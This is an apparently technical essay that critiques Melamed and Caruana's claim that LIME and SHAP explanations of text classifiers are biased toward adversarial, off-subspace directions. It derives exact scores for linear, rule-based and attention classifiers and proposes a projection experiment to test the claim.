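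The script that Melamed and Caruana explain downloads an encoded file, decodes and decrypts it, and runs the result. The gradient norm picked the first few tokens, which only set the security protocol for network connections. LIME highlighted neutral coding phrases and canonical file names. SHAP also highlighted canonical phrases, along with a hyphen, a dot and some neutral words. Melamed and Caruana count the canonical tokens as mistakes. They report even less overlap with the gradient norm here than for the review, saying that LIME and SHAP picked "a word" with a large gradient norm.

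In the appendix on the film review, Melamed and Caruana remark that one can show the bias in simple cases. They do not define the simple cases or the bias, or say what replaces a removed word. In the two-word classifier, the bias depended on the replacement, so the remark can be true only with a condition on what the replacement is.

### The filter that Melamed and Caruana propose

Their own method relies on two predictions from the theory of leftover weights: off-subspace gradients should be long, and they should point in unrelated directions in networks trained from different seeds. Melamed and Caruana therefore look for words whose gradients are short and agree across networks:

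1. Train the same network several more times, each time from a new seed.
2. Compute the gradient of every word of the text, both in the classifier under study and in each of the $t$ retrained networks.
3. Discard every word whose gradient in the classifier under study is longer than a threshold.
4. For each remaining word $j$, average the absolute cosine similarity between its gradient $g_j$ in the classifier and its gradient $g_j^{(i)}$ in each retrained network:

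$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left| \cos\left(g_j,\ g_j^{(i)}\right) \right|.$$

5. Return the ten words with the highest $\alpha_j$.

They choose the threshold by eye. They divide the gradient lengths by the maximum, plot a histogram and look for a gap, which they find at 0.1 for the review. They use the same value for the script, although most of the lengths plotted for the script are below 0.1 and most of those for the review are above it.

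They also suggest a threshold of order $1/\sqrt{p}$, or 0.125 for embeddings of 64 numbers. The number of words seems more relevant than the size of the embeddings, since a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over $n$ words gives each word a share of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 for 500 words. Scaling by the maximum makes either figure hard to apply, because one word with an extremely long gradient can push all the others below the threshold.

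From the review, the filter selected words in phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". From the script, it selected "URI", "Convert", "FromBase64String", "UTF8" and "Invoke-Expression", which are used to fetch, decode and run the hidden code. Melamed and Caruana call this "an excellent explanation".

This approach requires a few extra training runs and access to the networks' gradients, which LIME and SHAP do not need. Melamed and Caruana do not report how many networks they retrained. Once the networks are trained, each explanation takes one gradient computation per network, while LIME by default runs the classifier 5,000 times.

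The filter has several weaknesses as a measure of importance. It discards a word with a long gradient even if the gradient lies mostly within the data subspace, and that word could be the one that decides the prediction. It ranks the remaining words only by how well their gradients agree, so a word with a scaled gradient length of 0.001 and an average cosine of 0.9 ranks above one with a length of 0.09 and a cosine of 0.8, though the classifier barely responds to the first. Because the filter uses the absolute value of the cosine, it also counts gradients that point in exactly opposite directions as perfect agreement.

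The filter also returns ten words even if no gradients agree. Two random vectors of 64 numbers have an average absolute cosine of about 0.10. With five retrained networks and 85 words, the word with the highest average would be close to 0.2 by chance. Melamed and Caruana don't report their cosines, so we can't check them against this figure. Comparing gradients also requires the networks to share their word embeddings, and Melamed and Caruana don't say whether the retrained networks did.

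### How much two texts can show

An overlap of "a few" words is close to what chance would produce. If LIME and the gradient norm each picked ten of the review's about 65 distinct words at random, the two lists would share 1.5 words on average, and three or more in about 18 per cent of cases. Even a larger overlap would not prove a shared fault, since two accurate measures of importance should also agree.

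That the highlighted words are mostly neutral is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even on a generous count, only about a dozen of the review's 65 distinct words express an opinion, so a random list of ten would contain about eight neutral words. A good explanation should contain fewer, but any method that works badly on this text, for whatever reason, could produce a mostly neutral list.

Melamed and Caruana also apply the label inconsistently. They call it a mistake that LIME marked "plot" as negative, yet they cite "impossible plot" as a success of their own filter. If that phrase counts against the film, LIME correctly gave "plot" some of the negative weight. "Gets" is similar, since it occurs in the sentence that rates the film 1 out of 10.

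All of these judgements concern plausibility. Melamed and Caruana ran no faithfulness test, such as checking whether removing the filter's words changes the prediction more than removing LIME's does. The distinction matters in their own example of a malware detector that recognises a script by telltale variable names, which an attacker could easily change. A faithful explanation of that detector would highlight the variable names and so reveal the weakness, whereas one that highlighted only the harmful commands would look better to an analyst but hide it.

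A proper assessment would need the overlap and the share of neutral words over a whole test set, as well as the settings of both methods, including the replacement token. Melamed and Caruana report none of these. The preprint has only one version, dated 22 November 2023, and Melamed's website lists the work as a workshop paper. Searches by title turn up no replication or extension, but they could easily miss a follow-up published under a different title.

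### Other explanations for the same highlights

Random sampling can put a word on LIME's list. Suppose LIME's linear function typically misses the classifier's probability by 0.1 on an altered text. With 5,000 samples and the default bandwidth, each word's score then has a standard error of roughly 0.004. Noise of this size could not produce a score of 0.05, but it could determine which barely relevant words fill the last places on the list and whether a word such as "getting" appears as positive or negative. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) uses adversarial attacks to study LIME's stability on text classifiers. Noise is a less likely cause of the SHAP highlights if Melamed and Caruana used the library's default estimator for text, which works through a tree of word groups instead of fitting random samples.

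That estimator can assign credit to a group of tokens without working out each token's share, which could explain why the hyphen and the dot are highlighted. The script contains hyphens inside commands such as "Invoke-Expression", so a highlighted hyphen may have received part of the credit for the whole command. The hyphen may also matter in its own right, because removing it breaks up the command's name.

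The replacement can affect the score through its ordinary meaning, without any adversarial direction. The SHAP library's fallback replacement is "...", which reviewers also use and which appears three times in this review. If the LSTM's preprocessing kept punctuation and the network had learned to associate "..." with complaints, hiding any word would make the review look more negative, so neutral words would appear to count in the film's favour.

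Finally, the classifier may rely on the highlighted words. Reviewers may mention the plot more often when they dislike it, which would make "plot" useful evidence of a negative review. Canonical tokens could also be informative. If the harmless scripts came mostly from a company's own machines and the malicious ones from elsewhere, placeholders for user names would be more common in the harmless class. Melamed and Caruana describe the canonical file names as shared across all the input data but do not give their frequency in each class. If the classifier had learned such a difference, an explanation that highlighted the placeholder would correctly reveal a flaw in the classifier.

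### An experiment that would separate them

The direct way to test for a bias toward adversarial directions is to remove those directions and see whether the scores change. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the data subspace, estimated from training texts, and define a second classifier

$$f_\Pi(x) = f(\Pi x).$$

If real texts lie in the data subspace, $\Pi$ leaves them unchanged, so $f$ and $f_\Pi$ give the same output on every real text. But the gradient of $f_\Pi$ has no component outside the subspace. Any difference between a word's scores under $f$ and $f_\Pi$ must therefore come from the parts of the altered texts outside the subspace. This comparison works for an LSTM as well as for the simple networks in the theorems, because $\Pi$ changes only the input.

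In the two-word example, $\Pi$ sets the second number of each embedding to zero. With the replacement $(0, -0.2)$, applying $\Pi$ lowers the LIME score of "plot" from 0.70 to 0.10 and its SHAP score from 0.75 to 0.15. These are the scores "plot" had with the harmless replacement, so the whole excess was due to the adversarial direction.

Real texts lie only approximately in a subspace, so one would first have to check on held-out texts that $f$ and $f_\Pi$ give nearly the same outputs. The number of texts used to estimate $\Pi$ also needs to be well above the number of directions it keeps. Otherwise $\Pi$ would remove directions present in real texts, and the test would wrongly attribute ordinary behaviour to adversarial directions.

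Two further checks address the other causes. Repeating LIME with new random samples measures the noise, and averaging the runs reduces it. Repeating both methods with several replacements for the removed words, including deletion, an unknown-word token and ordinary words, shows how much the scores depend on the replacement. The table gives the expected result for a neutral word with a high score.

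| Cause of the high score | New random samples | New replacement | Projection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Changes | No change beyond noise | No change beyond noise |
| Adversarial direction | Stable | Usually changes | Falls |
| Ordinary meaning of the replacement | Stable | Changes | Stable |
| Real reliance on the word | Stable | Mostly stable | Stable |

For SHAP, one would also compare the default estimator with Kernel SHAP, which does not assign credit to groups. If a hyphen scores highly only under the default estimator, its score probably comes from its neighbours.

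Several causes can contribute to one score, so it would be useful to measure how much each contributes over many texts. A few hundred test texts per dataset would be a reasonable start. People would label the neutral words before seeing any explanations, and one would then count how many of those words reach the top ten without the projection ($f$) and with it ($f_\Pi$). Repeating the count for several seeds, with the embeddings frozen, would show whether the result holds beyond a single training run. If the two counts are similar, adversarial directions are not the main reason LIME and SHAP highlight neutral words, even if those words have large gradients.

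## When word removal picks up adversarial directions in a linear classifier

If a classifier's score is linear in the word embeddings, a few lines of algebra give the exact LIME and SHAP scores, so the projection experiment is unnecessary. The off-subspace part of the classifier's weights affects a word's score only if removing the word moves the input out of the data subspace. The derivation below is original, although several published papers contain parts of it. The condition implies that the remark by Melamed and Caruana is true for some linear classifiers and replacement embeddings and false for others.

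### The score of a word is its weight times its displacement

Let the classifier's score for a text of $n$ words be

$$f(e_1, \dots, e_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot e_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and each position has its own weight vector $w_i$ of $p$ numbers. The word gradient of word $j$ is then $w_j$, whatever the text.

Suppose that both methods hide a word by putting one fixed replacement embedding $r$ in its place. Hiding word $j$ changes its term in the sum from $w_j \cdot e_j$ to $w_j \cdot r$ and leaves every other term alone. The difference is

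$$\phi_j = w_j \cdot (e_j - r),$$

and it is the same whichever other words are hidden. Shapley values and the Partition estimator's Owen values are both averages of such differences, so SHAP gives word $j$ the value $\phi_j$ either way.

For LIME, let $z_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is hidden. The output on an altered text is

$$y = \Bigl(b + \sum_i w_i \cdot r\Bigr) + \sum_i z_i\, w_i \cdot (e_i - r).$$

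This is already linear in the $z_i$, so least squares without a ridge penalty fits it exactly, however LIME weights the samples. The coefficient of word $j$ is again $\phi_j$, as long as the samples vary enough to determine the coefficients.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves the same formula for images, where LIME hides patches of similar colour by filling each with its average colour or a colour the user picks. For a linear classifier, the coefficient of a patch is the sum over its pixels of the weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement. It does not depend on the bandwidth. Treating the $p$ numbers of an embedding as the pixels of a patch gives $w_j \cdot (e_j - r)$.

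The next step brings in the data subspace. The displacement $D_j$ of word $j$ is the original input minus the input after the replacement, so it equals $e_j - r$ at position $j$ and zero everywhere else. Write $w$ for all the weight vectors strung together, and split it into a part $w_P$ inside the data subspace and a part $w_\perp$ orthogonal to it. Then

$$\phi_j = w_P \cdot D_j + w_\perp \cdot D_j.$$

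The second term is the bias toward adversarial directions. It is zero if the altered text lies in the data subspace, because the original text also lies there and so $D_j$ does too. If the altered text lies outside the subspace, the bias is the dot product of $w_\perp$ with the off-subspace component of $D_j$, which is zero only if the two are orthogonal.

Gradient descent leaves $w_\perp$ at its random initial value, as in the two-layer network, so we can also estimate the size of the bias. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, a word's bias is normally distributed across seeds, with mean zero and standard deviation $\beta$ times the length of the off-subspace component of $D_j$.

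For 32,000 inputs, the standard choice is $\beta = 1/\sqrt{32{,}000} \approx 0.0056$. Suppose again that 52 of the 64 directions at each position are unused, and that the replacement embedding has an entry of about 1 in each. The off-subspace component then has length $\sqrt{52} \approx 7.2$, and the bias has a standard deviation of 0.04. Among 85 words, the largest bias would typically be about 0.1. If a dozen opinion words together produce a score of 1, each contributes about 0.08, so a bias of 0.1 could rank a neutral word above a typical opinion word.

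The bias is as likely to be negative as positive. Averaging a word's score over ten classifiers with different seeds and the same embeddings would cut the score's standard deviation from 0.04 to about 0.013. Averaging gradient norms would not help in this way, because norms are never negative and so cannot cancel.

### A neutral word that overtakes "poor"

In a two-word example text, $f$ is the score for a positive review and $b = 0$. Each embedding has two numbers, and the second is always 0 in real texts. "Poor" has the embedding $(2, 0)$ and the weight vector $(-1, 0.2)$. "Gets" has the embedding $(0.2, 0)$ and the weight vector $(-0.1, 3)$.

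The score of the text is $-2 - 0.02 = -2.02$, so the review is negative. Raising the second number of "gets" by 0.68 makes the score positive. Changing the first number of "poor" instead would require lowering it by more than 2, which is more than the distance from "poor" to zero. The second axis is therefore the adversarial one.

The gradient norms are $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.02$ for "poor" and $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 3^2} = 3.00$ for "gets", so the neutral word ranks first.

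With the replacement $(0, 0)$, the removal scores are $-1 \times 2 = -2$ for "poor" and $-0.1 \times 0.2 = -0.02$ for "gets", so the score for "poor" is 100 times as large in magnitude. The 3 has no effect because the displacement of "gets", $(0.2, 0)$, has a second coordinate of zero.

With the replacement $(0, 1)$, the displacement of "poor" becomes $(2, -1)$ and that of "gets" becomes $(0.2, -1)$. Their scores are $-2 - 0.2 = -2.2$ and $-0.02 - 3 = -3.02$, so "gets" has the larger score in magnitude. If another seed had produced a weight of $-3$ instead of 3, the score of "gets" would be $-0.02 + 3 = +2.98$, and it would appear in an explanation as strong evidence for a positive review. The text's score is $-2.02$ for all these classifiers and replacements.

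| Word | Gradient norm | LIME and SHAP, r = (0, 0) | LIME and SHAP, r = (0, 1) | r = (0, 1), sign of the 3 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "poor" | 1.02 | −2.00 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| "gets" | 3.00 | −0.02 | −3.02 | +2.98 |

The replacement does not have to lie far outside the subspace. With $r = (0, t)$ and the original weights, "gets" overtakes "poor" once $t$ exceeds 0.71. Experiments are needed to find which real replacement tokens have such a component, because it cannot be derived from the algebra.

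For SHAP users, an extreme output on the text with every word hidden is a warning sign that is easy to check. With $r = (0, 1)$, this output is $0.2 + 3 = 3.2$, which is strongly positive for a review with no words in it. An extreme output does not prove that an adversarial direction is responsible, since the ordinary meaning of the replacement could also cause it.

The example depends on each position having its own weights. Many linear text classifiers instead add up the embeddings and apply one weight vector $w$ to the sum. Every word then has the same gradient, so the gradient norm cannot rank words. The removal score is $w \cdot e_j - w \cdot r$, and a replacement $r$ outside the subspace shifts every word's score by the same amount. The shift preserves the order of the signed scores but can change which words look important, because importance is usually judged by absolute value. With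 $w = (-1, -3)$ and $r = (0, 1)$, the shift is $+3$. "Poor" goes from $-2$ to $+1$ and "gets" from $-0.2$ to $+2.8$, so the neutral word has the larger score and both words appear to support a positive classification. A typical symptom would be mildly positive scores for neutral words throughout a text.

### When a replacement of zero is not safe

The replacement $(0, 0)$ was harmless in the example because the two words' first numbers can occur in any combination. When features depend on each other in the data, changing only one of them can move the input out of the data subspace, even if the new value is common.

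*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with loan applications. A linear classifier weights an applicant's gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1, so it discriminates heavily. The bank then adds the tax paid as a third feature. Every applicant pays 40 per cent of their income in tax, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is always zero, and adding 1,000 times this expression to the score changes no decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax.

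For a male applicant (gender = 1) with an income of 1 in the example's units, the score is 1.0 before and after the change. Originally, setting features to zero one at a time gave 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. Now it gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for tax, which makes gender look irrelevant. A tax bill can be zero, but not for an applicant with an income of 1. Setting income and tax to zero together gives 0.1, the original value for income.

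Anders and colleagues devised this as a way for a bank to hide discrimination. They also prove a more general version for data on a curved surface, in which one can alter a classifier's gradients almost at will without changing any output on the data. Random initial weights can have the same effect by accident. Suppose a linear classifier of word counts is trained on texts in which "Los" and "Angeles" only occur together. The two counts are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights, and gradient descent leaves their difference at its initial value. Deleting "Los" alone lowers the classifier's score by half the sum plus half that leftover difference, while deleting both words lowers it by only the sum.

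As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose projecting an explanation onto the directions in which the data vary. In a linear classifier, this replaces $w$ with $w_P$, as the projected classifier $f_\Pi$ also does. Neutral words may stay in the list, because $w_P$ can be large for a neutral word, for example if the word is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the class but helps cancel noise in other features.

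Whether SHAP picks up adversarial directions also depends on which of its three versions is used. For a linear score, the marginal version gives $w_j \cdot (e_j - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean of the replacements it draws from real texts. This avoids strange replacement embeddings but still breaks up pairs such as "Los Angeles". The conditional version uses only real texts, which all lie in the data subspace, so $w_\perp$ does not affect the scores, and the same argument applies to nonlinear classifiers. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values this way, so their version is free of the bias whenever the texts lie exactly in a subspace. The SHAP library's fixed replacement can introduce the bias. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report such scores, so that readers can tell what assumptions about absent features lie behind them.

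### Integrated gradients belong with SHAP

The difference between gradient norms and removal scores might seem to come from the use of derivatives. A method called integrated gradients shows otherwise. It starts from a reference input $x'$, here the text with every word replaced by $r$, moves in a straight line to the real text $x$, and averages the gradient along the way. The score of a word is

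$$\text{IG}_j = (e_j - r) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

In a linear classifier, the gradient is $w_j$ at every point on the line from $r$ to $e_j$, so the integrated gradients score is $w_j \cdot (e_j - r)$. With $r = (0, 1)$, integrated gradients give −2.2 for "poor" and −3.02 for "gets", the same scores as LIME and SHAP. With $r = (0, 0)$, they give −2 and −0.02. The important difference is between scores that multiply the gradient by a displacement and scores that take the gradient's length.

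*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes this divide for the case where each feature is a single number and is replaced with zero when removed. On a linear function with weights $w$, the plain gradient and methods that average over added noise return $w$. LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides one feature at a time, return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The paper confirms this on 100 test points, using a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country.

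The paper's preference between the two groups is the opposite of what a concern about adversarial directions would suggest. It holds that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model, so it recommends gradients for continuous data. But if part of $w$ is left over from initialization, recovering $w$ exactly means recovering that part too, while a score that multiplies by a displacement inside the data subspace leaves it out. The recommendation doesn't apply to text, since word choices are discrete, and the paper considers none of the eight methods it studies suitable for discrete inputs in general.

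In a further experiment in the paper, on a neural network with three hidden layers, the displacement methods identified unimportant features better when the test replaced those features with zeros. Gradients and their noise-averaged version did better when the test added random noise. A faithfulness test that adds noise to word embeddings would therefore tend to give gradient norms higher scores because they are sensitive to adversarial directions.

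Deep networks are not linear, so the formula may hold only partly for them. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients summed over each patch, using LIME's replacement image as the reference. They took the top five patches from each method and divided the number of shared patches by the number that appear in either list. On CIFAR-10 this overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three standard networks, where random lists would give 0.05. Even where the lists agreed, the values the two methods gave to patches differed considerably. Classifiers that change in jumps, such as random forests, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the link between LIME and integrated gradients disappears for them.

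### Adding noise to the embeddings

A published theorem directly implies a bias toward adversarial directions for one version of LIME. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies this version, called continuous LIME or C-LIME. It draws points from a normal distribution centred on the input, rather than hiding features, and runs the model on each point. It then fits a linear function by ordinary least squares, without sample weights or a penalty.

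In expectation, C-LIME provably gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over the same noisy copies of the input. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the expected coefficient of coordinate $k$ is the covariance between the model's output and that coordinate, divided by $\sigma^2$. For a linear score with weights $w$, the covariance is $\sigma^2 w_k$, so the coefficient is $w_k$.

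For the embeddings in the example, C-LIME would return $(-1, 0.2)$ for "poor" and $(-0.1, 3)$ for "gets". Reducing each vector to its length gives the gradient norms, 1.02 and 3.00. The bias is then present without any choice of replacement token, because C-LIME doesn't use one.

Even here, the cause is the displacement out of the data subspace. The theorem requires the noise to have an invertible covariance matrix, so the noise reaches every direction of the input space. If the noise were confined to the data subspace, changes in the output would depend only on $w_P$, and a fit to those outputs would contain no information about $w_\perp$.

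Agarwal and colleagues tested their theorem with small neural networks on simulated points, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, but not on text. The two explanations converged with as few as 100 noisy points, far fewer than the theory requires. Noise on embeddings may be the simple case that Melamed and Caruana had in mind for LIME, but it cannot account for their whole remark, which also covers SHAP, a method that adds no noise.

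### LIME on linear TF-IDF classifiers

The closest published result for LIME's text version concerns linear classifiers of TF-IDF vectors. TF-IDF represents a text by one number for each word of the vocabulary. The number is the word's count $m_j$ in the text times a factor $v_j$ that is larger for words found in few documents, and the whole vector is then scaled to length 1:

$$\varphi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}.$$

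For a classifier $f = \sum_j \lambda_j \varphi_j$, Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's coefficient for word $j$ is about $1.36\, \lambda_j \varphi_j$, so a word with zero weight $\lambda_j$ gets a coefficient near zero.

The factor 1.36 comes from the scaling. Deleting words shortens the vector, so dividing by its length raises the values of the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate this effect for an infinite bandwidth, which weights all samples equally, and a long text in which no word dominates. In samples that contain word $j$, LIME has deleted a third of the other words on average, which multiplies $\varphi_j$ by $1/\sqrt{1 - 1/3} \approx 1.22$. In samples that contain both word $j$ and another given word, it has deleted a quarter on average, and the multiplier is $1/\sqrt{1 - 1/4} \approx 1.15$. The regression combines them as $3 \times 1.22 - 2 \times 1.15 = 1.36$. In 100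 runs at LIME's default bandwidth on a text of 29 distinct words, the coefficients matched the prediction well.

This is good news for LIME on the question that Mardaoui and Garreau ask. It neither confirms nor refutes the claim about adversarial directions, because their weights $\lambda_j$ are arbitrary fixed numbers. The formula passes on a word's weight in the same way whether training determined that weight or it was left over from initialization.

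If each word in the pair "Los Angeles" has a TF-IDF value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1, the pair adds 0.04 to the score, and LIME gives each word about 0.03. If the weights are 2.1 and −1.9, the pair still adds 0.04 and the classifier behaves identically on every real text, but LIME is biased, giving the two words +0.57 and −0.52. If the training texts instead span the TF-IDF space, $w_\perp$ is zero and LIME is unbiased under the same formula.

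### Penalties, repeated words and shifted positions

Unlike the idealised version, LIME's default fit includes a ridge penalty equal to the sum of the squared coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau neglect this penalty because the samples far outnumber the words. At the default bandwidth on a long text, the penalty shrinks the differences between word scores by only about 0.2 per cent with 5,000 samples, but by about a fifth with 50. It does not correct the bias, because it shrinks the part of a score due to $w_\perp$ as much as the rest.

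Selecting words has a larger effect than the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest first choosing the most important words, then fitting the linear function to those alone. LIME's samples differ in how many words they lack, so the presence of any two words is correlated, at about 0.2 with the default bandwidth. The chosen words therefore pick up some of the effect of the omitted ones. If LIME keeps ten words of a long text, each coefficient gains about 7 per cent of the summed scores of all the omitted words. In a classifier with shared weights, a strange replacement can give every neutral word a small score of the same sign. Omitting dozens of these words could then noticeably shift the ten remaining coefficients.

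By default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so the word's coefficient is the sum of their separate scores, and the biases can cancel. Suppose "gets" occurred at two positions whose weight vectors had 3 and −3 as their second components. With $r = (0, 1)$, its scores would be −3.02 and +2.98, and LIME's coefficient would be −0.04. SHAP's text component hides each occurrence separately and would show both large scores. If the classifier shares weights across positions, the biases are equal and add up instead.

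LIME's default deletion also moves later words forward. If the classifier has a separate weight vector for each position, the score is then not a linear function of which words are present, and the formula for $\phi_j$ fails. Suppose "gets" comes first, "poor" second, and padding has the embedding $(0, 0)$. Deleting "gets" moves "poor" to the first position, where the weight vector is $(-0.1, 3)$, and the score rises from −2.02 to −0.2. Shapley values calculated with deletion would be −0.92 for "gets" and −1.10 for "poor", compared with −0.02 and −2 when $(0, 0)$ replaces the hidden word. "Gets" seems to matter almost as much as "poor" because removing it puts "poor" where the classifier gives it little weight. No adversarial direction is involved, since the second number of every embedding stays at zero.

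## What happens in simple nonlinear classifiers

In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of removing a word depends on which other words are present, so no single product of weight and displacement gives the word's score. But as in the linear case, if a classifier is the sum of two functions, a word's score is the sum of its scores for the two. Shapley values have this property by definition, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove it for the values that LIME's coefficients converge to. The projection experiment, which subtracts the score under the projected classifier $f_\Pi$ from the score under $f$, therefore measures the word's score for $f - f_\Pi$. This function is zero on every real text if real texts lie in the data subspace. The size of the difference in scores depends on the classifier, and the three simple kinds below behave quite differently.

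### Rules about which words are present

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains all of $q$ particular words, and 0 otherwise. Mardaoui and Garreau derive LIME's coefficients for such a rule exactly, leaving aside sampling noise and the ridge penalty. Let $R_k$ be the average, over LIME's altered texts, of the sample weight times 1 if $k$ given words all remain and times 0 if not:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{s=1}^{d} \psi\!\left(\frac{s}{d}\right) \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{d-s-i}{d-i}.$$

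Their formula then simplifies to a statement about the gap between a word in the rule and a word outside it:

$$\beta_{\text{in}} - \beta_{\text{out}} = \frac{R_q - R_{q+1}}{R_1 - R_2}.$$

If the text is long and all samples count equally, $R_k$ is about $1/(k+1)$ and the gap is $6/((q+1)(q+2))$, which is 1 for a one-word rule, 0.5 for two words and 0.3 for three. At LIME's default bandwidth, the gaps are 1, 0.63 and 0.43.

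Their example is a small decision tree for restaurant reviews. It outputs 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything":

$$g = z_{\text{food}} + (1 - z_{\text{food}})\, z_{\text{about}}\, z_{\text{everything}}.$$

Multiplying out gives a one-word rule plus a two-word rule minus a three-word rule, and LIME's coefficients combine in the same way. At the default bandwidth on a long text, "food" gets $1 - 0.43 = 0.57$ and the other two words get $0.63 - 0.43 = 0.20$ each. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, and the results agreed with their exact predictions. The Shapley values are similar, at 2/3 for "food" and 1/6 for each of the other two words.

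If a review contains "food", "about" and "everything", deleting any one of them does not change the prediction, because the other two still satisfy the tree. The gradient is also zero almost everywhere. LIME and SHAP find the three words only because they delete several words at once, so the breadth of LIME's neighbourhood is an advantage here.

Words outside the rule get coefficients of order $1/d$ at most when the bandwidth is large. In the 35-word review, with all samples weighted equally, the formula gives each of them 0.0007. LIME for tabular data provably gives exactly zero to a feature that the classifier ignores. This is not true for text. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove it, and under their own formula a two-word rule in a 35-word text gives every other word −0.0008. Such small coefficients hardly matter in practice, since the noise in a single run of 5,000 samples is around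 0.01 for the tree. If a neutral word scores clearly higher than that, the rule uses it.

Removal methods can present such a rule differently. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces FRED, which looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the average output by a chosen fraction. For a rule that needs several words, FRED returns only the one with the fewest occurrences, because removing that word is enough to break the rule. LIME, by contrast, gives all the words in the rule the same score.

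These rules use no embeddings, so they have no off-subspace gradient. Their scores can still depend on how the classifier handles texts unlike those in its training data. Suppose again that "Los" and "Angeles" only occur together in the training texts. A rule that checks for "Los", one that checks for "Angeles" and one that requires both then give the same outputs on real data. LIME's scores for the two words are (1, 0) for the first rule, (0, 1) for the second and (0.63, 0.63) for the third. The data give a learning algorithm no reason to prefer any of these rules, so whether the explanation highlights one word, the other or both depends on an arbitrary choice.

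### One attention layer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive gradients and LIME coefficients for a classifier with a single attention layer, the main component of a transformer. Attention computes a weighted average over the words of a text, with weights that depend on those words. The layer can have several heads that do this in parallel, and the classifier averages their outputs.

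For one head, we can merge the paper's matrices into two vectors, $a$ and $c$. The product $a \cdot e_j$ determines how much attention word $j$ gets, and $c \cdot e_j$ is what the word contributes to the score:

$$f = \sum_j \alpha_j\, (c \cdot e_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(a \cdot e_j)}{\sum_i \exp(a \cdot e_i)}.$$

Here $e_j$ includes a vector that encodes the word's position, and the sums also run over the padding. In this notation, the paper's first theorem gives the word gradient

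$$g_j = \alpha_j \bigl[\, c + (c \cdot e_j - f)\, a \,\bigr].$$

The first term describes how the word's contribution changes while all attention weights stay fixed, and the second describes the shift in attention. Moving the embedding along $a$ increases the word's weight, which affects the score only if the word's contribution differs from the average, $f$. Both terms are proportional to $\alpha_j$, so a word with little attention tends to have a small gradient.

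All words share the same $a$ and $c$. If $c$ has a long off-subspace part, that part lengthens each word's gradient in proportion to the word's attention, so the gradient norm becomes nearly proportional to the attention weights. This failure differs from the random scrambling of ranks in the two-layer network.

The second theorem concerns LIME with a large bandwidth, on a long text in an even longer input window. It assumes that no word occurs twice and that LIME replaces hidden words with a filler token whose embedding, including the position, is $r_j$. For one head it reads

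$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2} \bigl[\, \alpha_j\, (c \cdot e_j) - \alpha_j^{r}\, (c \cdot r_j) \,\bigr],$$

where $\alpha_j^{r}$ is the attention that position $j$ would get in a text made only of fillers. The first term is the word's attention times its contribution, and the second is the same product for the filler. LIME therefore gives a word a score near zero if the filler would do the same job in its place. Lopardo and colleagues point out that this makes the choice of the filler's embedding important.

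Two details of the formula seem to be wrong. The factor of 3/2 should be 1, because the proof omits the fact that samples that keep word $j$ tend to have fewer deletions overall. This factor is the same for all words, so it does not affect their ranking. The more serious problem is that the formula omits the shift of a deleted word's attention to the remaining words. If every token, including the filler, made the same contribution, the output would never change and all LIME coefficients would be zero. But the formula would still give nonzero coefficients to words that draw more or less attention than the filler.

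The exact effect of replacing a single word is easy to calculate. Write $w_j = \exp(a \cdot e_j)$ and $w_r = \exp(a \cdot r_j)$, and let $W'$ be the sum of these exponentials over the altered text. Then

$$f(x) - f(x') = \frac{w_j\,(c \cdot e_j - f) - w_r\,(c \cdot r_j - f)}{W'}.$$

This resembles the theorem, except that contributions now count relative to the text's score $f$. The two nearly agree when $f$ is close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues report a very good match between their formula and LIME on one 99-token film review. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the predicted and actual coefficient vectors was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing the vectors' typical length.

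The filler's embedding enters the exact formula through $w_r$, the attention the filler receives, and $c \cdot r_j$, its contribution. An off-subspace part of the filler can affect both. As in the linear classifier with shared weights, a strange filler shifts all scores by similar amounts.

The gradient norm and the removal score differ most clearly for a word that gets a lot of attention but makes an average contribution. Suppose $c$ has length 1, $a$ has length 0.5 and is at right angles to $c$, and a filler would get a third of the attention that "plot" gets. The table shows the effect of removing one word by replacing it with a filler whose contribution is either average or 3 below average.

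| Word | Attention | Contribution minus f | Gradient norm | Removal, average filler | Removal, strange filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plot" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.38 |
| "dreadful" | 0.1 | −2 | 0.14 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

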